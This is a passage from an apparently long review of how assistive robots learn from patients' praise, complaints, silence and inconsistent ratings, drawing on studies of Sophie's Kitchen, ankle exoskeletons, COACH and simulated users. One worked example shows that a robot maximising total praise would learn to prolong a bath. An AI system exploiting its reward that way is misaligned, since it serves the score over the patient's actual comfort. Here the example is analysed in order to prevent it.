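Talking about the team did not increase feedback either, but it led people to rate their feedback as more helpful (5.7 out of 7, against 4.9) and the robot as less annoying (1.8 against 2.4). This might keep people commenting over months of use, but it might also make a patient reluctant to criticise a teammate. The study can't show whether the second happens because it measured how much feedback people gave, not how good it was.

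A bathing robot could use the early reminder by announcing a new movement and inviting comments before it starts: "I'm going to lift your arm now. Tell me if anything feels wrong." The patient would then know what to pay attention to and that complaining is allowed. Asking "Was that all right?" after the lift is closer to the prompts that produced 93% approval in the workshop.

### More praise than blame

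Researchers have found that people give machines more praise than blame. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught Sophie, a robot in a simulated kitchen, to bake a cake by using a mouse to send rewards from −1 to 1. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. Thomaz and Breazeal published a longer account in 2008, listed among the publications of MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* project.

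| Study | What people judged | Who started the feedback | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomaz and colleagues | Learning to bake a cake | The person | 70% |
| Candon | Playing a video game | The person, with two reminders | 84% |
| Coroiu and colleagues, volunteers | Keeping its distance | The person | 78% |
| Coroiu and colleagues, prompted | Keeping its distance | The software | 93% |

A high share of praise does not necessarily show bias, because the robot may have deserved it. The robot in the video game played well, and the one in the workshop always stopped before a collision. The best evidence of bias comes from the kitchen, where most people gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still acting largely at random.

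Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may treat the robot like a pupil who needs encouragement, and several participants believed that it would learn better from praise. Or they may stop punishing it because punishment seems to have no effect. Sophie's behaviour did not visibly change immediately after a punishment, so participants may have concluded that she was ignoring them.

This bias can distort what a robot learns. Suppose a patient praises 70% of a robot's wipes and criticises the other 30%, and the robot scores these as +1 and −1. The average wipe earns 0.4, so a bath with 20 wipes earns 8 points and one with 30 wipes earns 12. A robot that maximises the total will learn to prolong the bath. Subtracting the patient's average of 0.4 from every score removes this incentive. A type of wipe that the patient praises only 60% of the time then averages −0.2, which marks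 it as worse than usual. But the subtraction also removes information about whether the usual wipe is acceptable, a limitation that comparisons share.

Praise can also refer to something that has not happened yet. Participants in the kitchen study could attach a reward to an object, and 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. These rewards make sense only as hints to pick the object up. A patient may say "good" as the robot's arm moves towards their itchy shoulder, even though its elbow is pressing on their stomach. If the robot applies the praise to its last action, it will wrongly learn that the patient likes the pressure.

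### What silence may mean

A patient who gives no feedback may be content. They may also be busy, like the players who had to shoot and steer while judging a teammate, or resigned because earlier complaints changed nothing. In a mild example of resignation from the kitchen study, many people at first tried attaching rewards to objects, but stopped when they noticed that this did not seem to work. Those rewards had no special effect on Sophie's learning.

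Gunes and Churamani warn that people may give less feedback as an interaction goes on, but in the kitchen study people gave more feedback per action over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues attribute the rise to people realising that their feedback was helping. A patient who comments less over time may therefore have stopped believing that their comments make a difference, and it would be a mistake to assume that they are more satisfied.

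The designer's assumption about silence can determine which behaviour a robot prefers. Suppose a robot has lifted a patient's arm ten times slowly and ten times quickly, scoring praise as +1 and a complaint as −1. The patient complained about two of the slow lifts and said nothing about the other eight. Of the fast lifts, the patient complained about three, praised three and said nothing about four.

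| How the robot treats silence | Average for the slow lift | Average for the fast lift | Lift it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As approval (+1) | 0.6 | 0.4 | Slow |
| As neutral (0) | −0.2 | 0 | Fast |
| As missing, and leaves it out | −1 | 0 | Fast |

A robot that ignores silence, as in Knox and Stone's keypress method, rates the slow lift only on the two complaints, even though the patient may have been happy the other eight times.

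A more careful robot would estimate how likely the patient is to stay silent when a lift is comfortable and when it is uncomfortable. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to the two cases, and the patient then says nothing during five lifts.

| Patient | Chance of silence if comfortable | Chance of silence if uncomfortable | Probability that the lift is comfortable after five silences |
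|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks up readily | 80% | 40% | 97% |
| Busy | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Resigned, but still gives some praise | 80% | 95% | 30% |

The same five silences are strong evidence of comfort from the first patient, no evidence from the second and evidence of discomfort from the third. The robot will rarely know which type of patient it has. If it gives the three types probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, five silences raise the probability of comfort to only 64%. After 20 silences, the probability falls to 43%, because someone who speaks up readily would almost certainly have said something by then. A robot that assumed every patient speaks up readily would by then be nearly certain that the lift was comfortable.

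Asking can help separate these cases, and it is essential for patients who can answer a question but can't reach a button or easily start a conversation. Good times to ask are during a long silence and right after the robot has come unusually close or pressed unusually hard. The question should be about that moment and make it easy to complain, for example "Was that too hard on your shoulder?" A resigned patient may still say no to avoid a fuss, so the robot should treat a polite answer to a routine question as weak evidence.

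A visible response to complaints may do more to prevent resignation than any wording. Thomaz and colleagues proposed that when someone criticises the robot, it should undo its last action where possible, for example by putting down an object it has just picked up. A washing robot would therefore ease off as soon as the patient objects, unless it is holding them up.

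## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

A patient who comments on every wipe a robot makes may call one too hard on Monday and not object to an identical one on Tuesday. Repeatability is how closely a person's answers agree when the robot repeats the same behaviour. If repeatability is low, the robot needs many answers to learn anything, and if the person's wishes have changed, the older answers may mislead it. Two studies of ankle exoskeletons tested repeatability, and their results seem to conflict.

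### Tuning a push and rating comfort

Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, had 24 people without disabilities tune their own assistance while walking. According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings*, wearers tapped points on a blank touch-screen grid. One axis changed the strength of the push at the ankle and the other its timing, but the researchers did not tell wearers what they were tuning, so they chose by feel. Wearers took 105 seconds on average to choose a setting. Preferred strength ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres across people, but repeated choices by the same person had a standard deviation of only 1.7 newton-metres.

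El Husaini, Maberry and Martin (2023), in *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort*, asked for ratings instead. Fourteen young adults who had never used an exoskeleton walked for three minutes with each of about ten settings, then went through them all again in the same order. After each walk they answered "How comfortable are you?" by marking a 100-millimetre line, which also showed their previous mark. The researchers summed up the disagreement between the two rounds in a repeatability coefficient:

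RC = 2.77 × s

Here s is the standard deviation of one person's marks for one setting. Two marks for the same setting should differ by less than RC about 95% of the time. For comfort, s was 14 millimetres and RC was 39. The typical wearer's marks for all the settings spanned only 40 millimetres of the line, so two marks for the same setting could be about as far apart as the marks for the best and worst settings. For ratings of pain on the same kind of line, RC is usually 12 to 20 millimetres.

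By the same formula, the figures from Ingraham and colleagues imply that two tunings of push strength by one person should usually differ by less than 4.7 newton-metres, while preferences across people spanned 11.5. For timing, the standard deviation was 1.5% of the stride, which gives an RC of 4.2%, while preferences across people spanned only 5.1%. People therefore differed clearly in how strong a push they wanted, but their preferred timing varied hardly more than one person's did between attempts.

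The tuning study compares the variation in a person's repeated answers with the differences between people, while the rating study compares it with the differences between settings for one person. If everyone had liked 12 newton-metres, the tuning results would have looked poor even if each person had been just as consistent.

### How much agreement chance would produce

El Husaini and colleagues also checked whether wearers at least put the settings in the same order both times. For each pair of consecutive settings, they recorded whether the comfort mark rose, fell or stayed within 2 millimetres, then compared the two rounds.

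| | First round: higher | First round: no change | First round: lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round: higher | 20 | 13 | 12 |
| Second round: no change | 12 | 21 | 4 |
| Second round: lower | 14 | 10 | 19 |

The rounds matched in 60 of 125 cases, or 48%. That sounds like a coin flip, but there were three possible outcomes, so guessing would produce less agreement than 50%. The paper does not correct for chance, but its counts allow the calculation. The row totals are 45, 37 and 43, and the column totals are 46, 44 and 35. If the rounds were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

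(45 × 46 + 37 × 44 + 43 × 35) / 125² = 0.33

Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement gets from chance towards perfection:

kappa = (0.48 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.22

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the 125 cases are treated as independent, the 95% interval for kappa is roughly 0.09 to 0.35, so the wearers' answers were probably more consistent than chance, but not by much.

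Programs that learn from comparisons usually make the wearer pick one of two settings. The closest match to that choice is the 65 cases where the mark moved both times. It moved in the same direction in 39 of them (60%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Why the results differ

The most convincing explanation is that tuning is easier than rating. Someone tuning with a touch screen can try two settings a few seconds apart, go back to the first, and correct a bad tap with the next one. Someone rating a setting has to sum up three minutes of walking with a single mark on a line. The rater also has to place the mediocre settings, while the tuner only has to find the best one.

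El Husaini and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie between comfort and preference, since people might choose a setting mainly for stability or ease of walking. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) also lists comfort and stability among many factors in how people experience a device. But El Husaini's wearers also rated how helpful the push was as the foot left the ground, and those answers were even less repeatable, with an RC of 46 millimetres, although the researchers had expected this narrower question to produce less variable answers. This result makes it less likely that the word "comfortable" was the main problem, though helpfulness is not the same as preference.

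The length of each trial may also matter. Some wearers said they noticed a change at first but could no longer tell by the end of the three-minute trial. In several preference studies, people answered after a few steps. Their quick answers may be more repeatable because they capture a first impression. Someone who will wear the device all afternoon may care more about how it feels by the third minute, when several settings might suit them equally well.

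Some of the settings may have felt too similar to tell apart. Larger differences seem easier to detect, and Tucker and colleagues found that three wearers ranked the best, middling and worst gaits as the model had predicted. El Husaini and colleagues object that people who felt no difference should have given the same score both times, but their procedure weakens this objection. Before showing the line, they asked whether the wearer had felt any difference from the previous trial, and if not, they reused the previous mark. Suppose a wearer marks setting A at 50 in the first round and 70 in the second, and can't tell setting B from A in either. B also gets 50 and then 70, so one inconsistent answer counts twice. This could inflate the 39 millimetres, but it cannot explain the mismatched order, because B would be recorded as "no change" from A in both rounds.

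The wearers were also still getting used to the device. Eleven of the 14 had a substantially different map of comfortable settings in the second round, and for six of them the best region moved towards moderate settings. Half of the people in the tuning study already knew exoskeletons well. In *Reliability Analysis of Task Performance and Subjective Measures*, 24 people repeated tasks ten times in each of two sessions with exoskeletons designed for work. The measures, which included task times as well as opinions, were more reliable in the second session, which also supports this explanation.

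The two studies differed in device, question, trial length and participants' experience, so nobody can tell how much each difference affected the results. A better test would have the same people tune and rate the same exoskeleton after a few minutes' practice with very different settings.

### Repeat tests with other robots

People's answers can also change when the robot doesn't touch them. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people a questionnaire about a companion robot at home. Each participant read 40 scenes, such as one in which the robot's battery is low and it has a task in 25 minutes, and picked the best action from a list. One scene appeared twice. Of the 99 people with usable records, 43 picked the same action both times.

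Random picks would match about 10% of the time, so the 43% match rate is well above chance. But the most popular action in each scene made up 49% of all choices, so a robot could predict a person's answer about as well from other people's choices as from that person's own earlier answer on the same form. This comparison is rough, because the 49% covers all the scenes and is calculated from the same answers it is used to predict. Xu and colleagues also warn that one repeated question can't distinguish inattention from a real change in what someone wants.

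Studies can also compare what people say they want with how they later experience it. In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021), people chose beforehand how a robot should feed them, fit a shoe or put a jacket on them. The feeding choices included how close the robot should come. Most people could then tell whether the robot was following their choices, even if they had not seen the task before, and they were more satisfied when it was. This suggests that people's broad choices still hold after they experience the robot's help. The evidence is weaker for patients, because the participants did not depend on such help and the spoon was empty.

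### Noise, bias, drift and a change of mind

A person can give two different answers about the same behaviour for several reasons, and the robot should respond differently to each. Noise is random scatter around a stable opinion. Bias is an error that pushes the answers the same way every time, for example because the person is being polite. Drift is a gradual shift in how a person uses the scale while their order of preference stays the same. A real change of mind alters the order of preference.

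In the invented example below, a patient rates the comfort of a gentle wipe and a firm wipe from 0 to 100. In the first week, the patient's true opinions are 70 for the gentle wipe and 50 for the firm one. Each row shows one cause on its own.

| Cause | Week 1 | An hour later | Week 4 | An hour later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 70, 50 | 58, 63 | 74, 46 | 61, 57 |
| Bias | 90, 70 | 90, 70 | 90, 70 | 90, 70 |
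| Drift | 70, 50 | 70, 50 | 55, 35 | 55, 35 |
| Change of mind | 70, 50 | 70, 50 | 50, 70 | 50, 70 |

Researchers need repeats at both short and long intervals to tell noise from the slower changes. Noise is just as large after an hour as after three weeks, while drift and changes of mind show up mainly over the longer gap. Drift moves both marks together, so the patient still prefers the gentle wipe, whereas a change of mind leaves the patient with a lasting preference for the firm one.

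Of the four patients, the biased one repeats their answers most consistently, so a repeat test cannot detect bias. The virtual workshop's prompts, which drew 93% approval, might well have drawn the same approval the next day. Detecting bias takes other evidence, such as the patient's answer to someone not involved in their care, or a measurement of how hard the robot pressed.

Drift is an unlikely explanation for El Husaini and colleagues' results, because they found no steady rise or fall in the scores and drift should have left the order of the settings intact. But with only two rounds in one session, they could not separate noise from changes of mind. A third round would help, because it should match both earlier rounds about equally well if wearers were answering noisily, but match the second better if they had changed their minds while learning to walk in the device.

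### Wanting more with experience

People change what they want from robots. In the tuning study, first-time wearers chose a stronger push as the experiment went on. Knowledgeable wearers preferred a stronger push than beginners, but this is less convincing evidence of change, because people who enjoy strong assistance may be more likely to keep working with exoskeletons.

In *Characterizing the comfort limits of forces applied to the shoulders*, Yandell, Ziemnicki and colleagues (2020) measured how tolerance of force changes over days. Ten healthy young adults wore a shoulder harness or a soft sleeve on the thigh or shin, and a motor pulled downwards on it. Each pull was 50 newtons stronger than the last, until the person was too uncomfortable to want more and pressed an off-switch. Participants repeated this in four sessions, on average five or six days apart.

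| | Average comfort limit, day 1 | Average comfort limit, day 4 | Increase | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulders | 540 N | 649 N | 20% | 10 |
| Thigh | 709 N | 954 N | 35% | 10 |
| Shin | 658 N | 806 N | 22% | 7 |

The shin figures leave out three people who stopped those tests after reporting temporary discomfort on the third day. Their tolerance may not have been rising, so the 22% could overstate how much people get used to the force. But the researchers capped the force at 1,200 newtons in every trial, and some people reached that cap, so the averages could also understate the increase. The statistical tests pool repeated trials from the same few people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. On the shoulders, limits rose for seven people, fell for two and stayed about the same for one.

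Yandell and colleagues suggest that a device could increase its assistance over several days as its wearer gets used to it. The experiment does not show why the wearers' comfort limits rose. Their bodies may have adapted, or they may have come to trust the off-switch and waited longer before pressing it. Either way, the robot's fixed safety limit should not rise with the comfort limit.

What disabled people want from a robot also changes as they use it. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues had six blind people use a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum in three sessions over three weeks. When visitors blocked the way, participants could speak to them directly or press a button to have the robot say "Excuse me, please move." At first, participants tried the functions out of curiosity. Later, they increasingly let the robot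 speak in noisy or crowded places and spoke for themselves in quieter ones.

This pattern would look like indecision if the guide robot recorded only how often someone pressed the button. The same person may be quite consistent once the robot also takes the noise into account. Hata and colleagues did not repeat identical situations, so their study provides evidence of how preferences develop but does not measure repeatability. No study yet seems to have retested disabled people's comfort over weeks at home with a robot that touches them.

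### The same step, praised and punished

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether feedback depends on the learner's past performance. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares, and each was told that their dog was already bad, alright or good at this. In two rounds the dog behaved accordingly. In the third, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. After each step, the trainer set a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and +50 (generous reward).

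The first step of the third round was identical for everyone. People gave it an average score of 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Scores varied widely within each group, and the difference between the last two averages was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that people reward an improvement on bad behaviour, but not that they adjust their feedback to each level of skill. This result fits the later finding that people are stricter with a competent robot arm.

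MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH, around this result. It treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the robot currently does

Suppose a patient values a rough wipe at 2, an ordinary one at 5 and an excellent one at 8. If the robot nearly always wipes roughly, an ordinary wipe has an advantage of about 3, and the patient praises it. Once the robot nearly always wipes excellently, the same ordinary wipe has an advantage of about −3, and the patient complains. The patient's values have not changed, but a model with fixed utilities would treat this as noise or a change of mind.

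COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the feedback's numerical value. As the robot settles on the excellent wipe, the wipe's advantage approaches zero and the patient can stop praising it without harm, because COACH changes nothing when it gets no feedback. Knox and Stone's TAMER learns to predict the feedback itself, and MacGlashan and colleagues report that it can unlearn a good behaviour when the trainer's praise tapers off.

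Researchers used COACH to teach a small robot five behaviours, but none of the training concerned comfort. Like comparisons, this kind of feedback cannot show whether a wipe is acceptable, because a patient who is relieved that wiping no longer hurts badly may praise a wipe that still hurts a little.

People may also change their feedback when the robot has learned nothing. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that people judge whether a robot is learning mainly from its visible behaviour. In some of the studies, the robot followed a script but its gaze and responses made it seem to adapt, and people exaggerated their demonstrations or changed their timing to suit it. A patient who thinks the robot has understood may likewise stop complaining before anything has changed.

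### Learning from inconsistent answers

The simplest response to inconsistency is to assume noisier answers. A robot can estimate the noise by asking for the same comparison twice. If a person gives the answer that matches their real preference with probability p, and the errors are independent, the two answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

The 60% agreement in the exoskeleton ratings corresponds to a p of 72%. In the earlier example of the gentle and firm wipes, p was 88%, so two answers of "gentle" made the robot 98% sure. With a p of 72%, it would need four such answers to be equally sure.

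ROIAL, the gait-mapping program, used a noise level for people's answers that was fixed in advance. One level is unlikely to suit everyone, since repeatability coefficients in El Husaini's study ranged from 13 to 76 millimetres between wearers. If the level were set high enough for the most erratic wearer, a robot would keep asking consistent wearers questions they had already answered.

Averaging repeated marks reduces noise, but slowly: four marks for each setting would halve the 39 millimetres to about 20, close to the figure for pain. With ten settings and three-minute trials, collecting those marks would take two hours of walking, and by the end the wearer might be tired or want something else.

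A higher noise setting also does little for someone whose wishes have changed, because the robot treats the new answers as random variation. The robot can instead give old answers less weight. Suppose a wearer sets an exoskeleton's torque once a day, choosing 10 newton-metres for 30 days and then 14 for the next 10. A plain average of all 40 answers is 11 newton-metres. If each answer loses 10% of its remaining weight each day, the average is 12.6.

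Giving older answers less weight makes the estimate less accurate when the person has not changed. With the scatter that Ingraham and colleagues measured, the typical error after 40 days would be about 0.27 newton-metres for the plain average and 0.39 for the discounted average. Discounting suits preferences about strength or speed, but a complaint about a fragile hip should not count for less just because the patient made it a month ago.

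Another method adjusts how much the robot learns from each correction to how consistent the corrections have been. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar proposed it in 2015, and confusingly it is also called COACH. As *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) explains, the person says only "more" (+1) or "less" (−1), and the program keeps a running prediction H of what they will say in each situation:

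new H = old H + β × (correction − old H)

The robot then changes its action by an amount proportional to the size of H plus a small constant. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) also describes the prediction as a way to adapt the size of each update.

With β at 0.3 and H starting at 0, three requests for "more" bring H to 0.66. If the person says "more", "less", "more", H ends at 0.24, so with a constant of 0.1 the robot's next change is less than half as large. Smaller steps make sense whether the person is answering noisily or the robot keeps overshooting the right setting. They are less suitable when the person has changed their mind. If H has reached 1 and the person starts saying "less", H falls to 0.4 and then to −0.02, so the robot's changes shrink almost to the constant just when the person wants a different setting.

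*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) weights people by how consistently they answer repeated questions. Ten people looked at 1,800 scenes and selected the robot actions they preferred from five options. They saw 20 of the scenes twice, and the share of each person's decisions that stayed the same became that person's weight in the overall score for models built to predict people's preferences.

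The weighting only partly discounts careless answers. Participants selected 2.24 of the five actions on average, so someone selecting that many at random would repeat about half of their decisions by chance and still count about half as much as a perfectly consistent participant. Someone who ticked the first two boxes every time would get full weight, while someone who changed an answer after thinking again about a scene would lose some. Zhang and colleagues say the weighting is meant to separate real differences between people from careless answers, but comparing two answers from the same person cannot show whether the second was careless or better considered.

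### What simulated users leave out

Researchers often test a learning method on simulated users before trying it with people, because a program can answer thousands of questions without getting tired or hurt. A typical simulated user has a fixed utility for every behaviour and adds a fresh random error to each answer. The errors often follow the same formula that the learner assumes. Real people may break all three assumptions, so simulated results can overstate how well a method works.

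Averaging more answers reduces independent errors but not errors that last for a whole session. The comfort ratings had a standard deviation of 14 millimetres. If every error is independent, the average of 20 marks for the same behaviour has a typical error of about 3 millimetres, and the average of 100 marks has an error of 1.4 millimetres. If half of the variance instead comes from something that lasts all session, such as a sore ankle or a bad mood, the typical error is about 10 millimetres after either 20 or 100 marks. Someone who simulated only independent errors would conclude that the robot just needed to ask more questions that day, when it needed to ask on another day.

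Testing only on simulated users with fixed tastes can lead designers to choose the wrong method. In the exoskeleton example, the plain average does better than the discounted one as long as the wearer's preference stays at 10 newton-metres, so a designer who ran only such tests would choose the plain average. But for a wearer whose preference had moved to 14, it would still be 3 newton-metres off after ten days.

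Language models can also stand in for people, but in one study their answers varied less. Xu and colleagues gave their household scenes to seven models, each playing 16 personalities. For the same number of answers, people chose an average of 4.68 different actions per scene, while the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46. A robot tested only on these simulated people would encounter too few unusual preferences.

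The models are not perfectly consistent either. In *Robots in the City* (2026), two models took on personas and chose between pictures of streets with a delivery robot, a humanoid or no robot. When the researchers repeated a question, the models made the same choice 81% and 82% of the time. This fell to 74% and 75% when the researchers also swapped which picture was on the left and which was on the right. For the choice between no robot and a delivery robot, one model made the same choice only 52% of the time after a swap, close to the 50% expected by chance. People can also favour one side of a screen, but there is no reason to expect their inconsistency to match a model's in size or cause.

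A fairer simulation would include users who get used to the robot, have bad days and judge each behaviour against the last few. It would also report how well the method works with the worst of them. El Husaini and colleagues published their data, so a designer could already build a simulated user as inconsistent as their 14 walkers.
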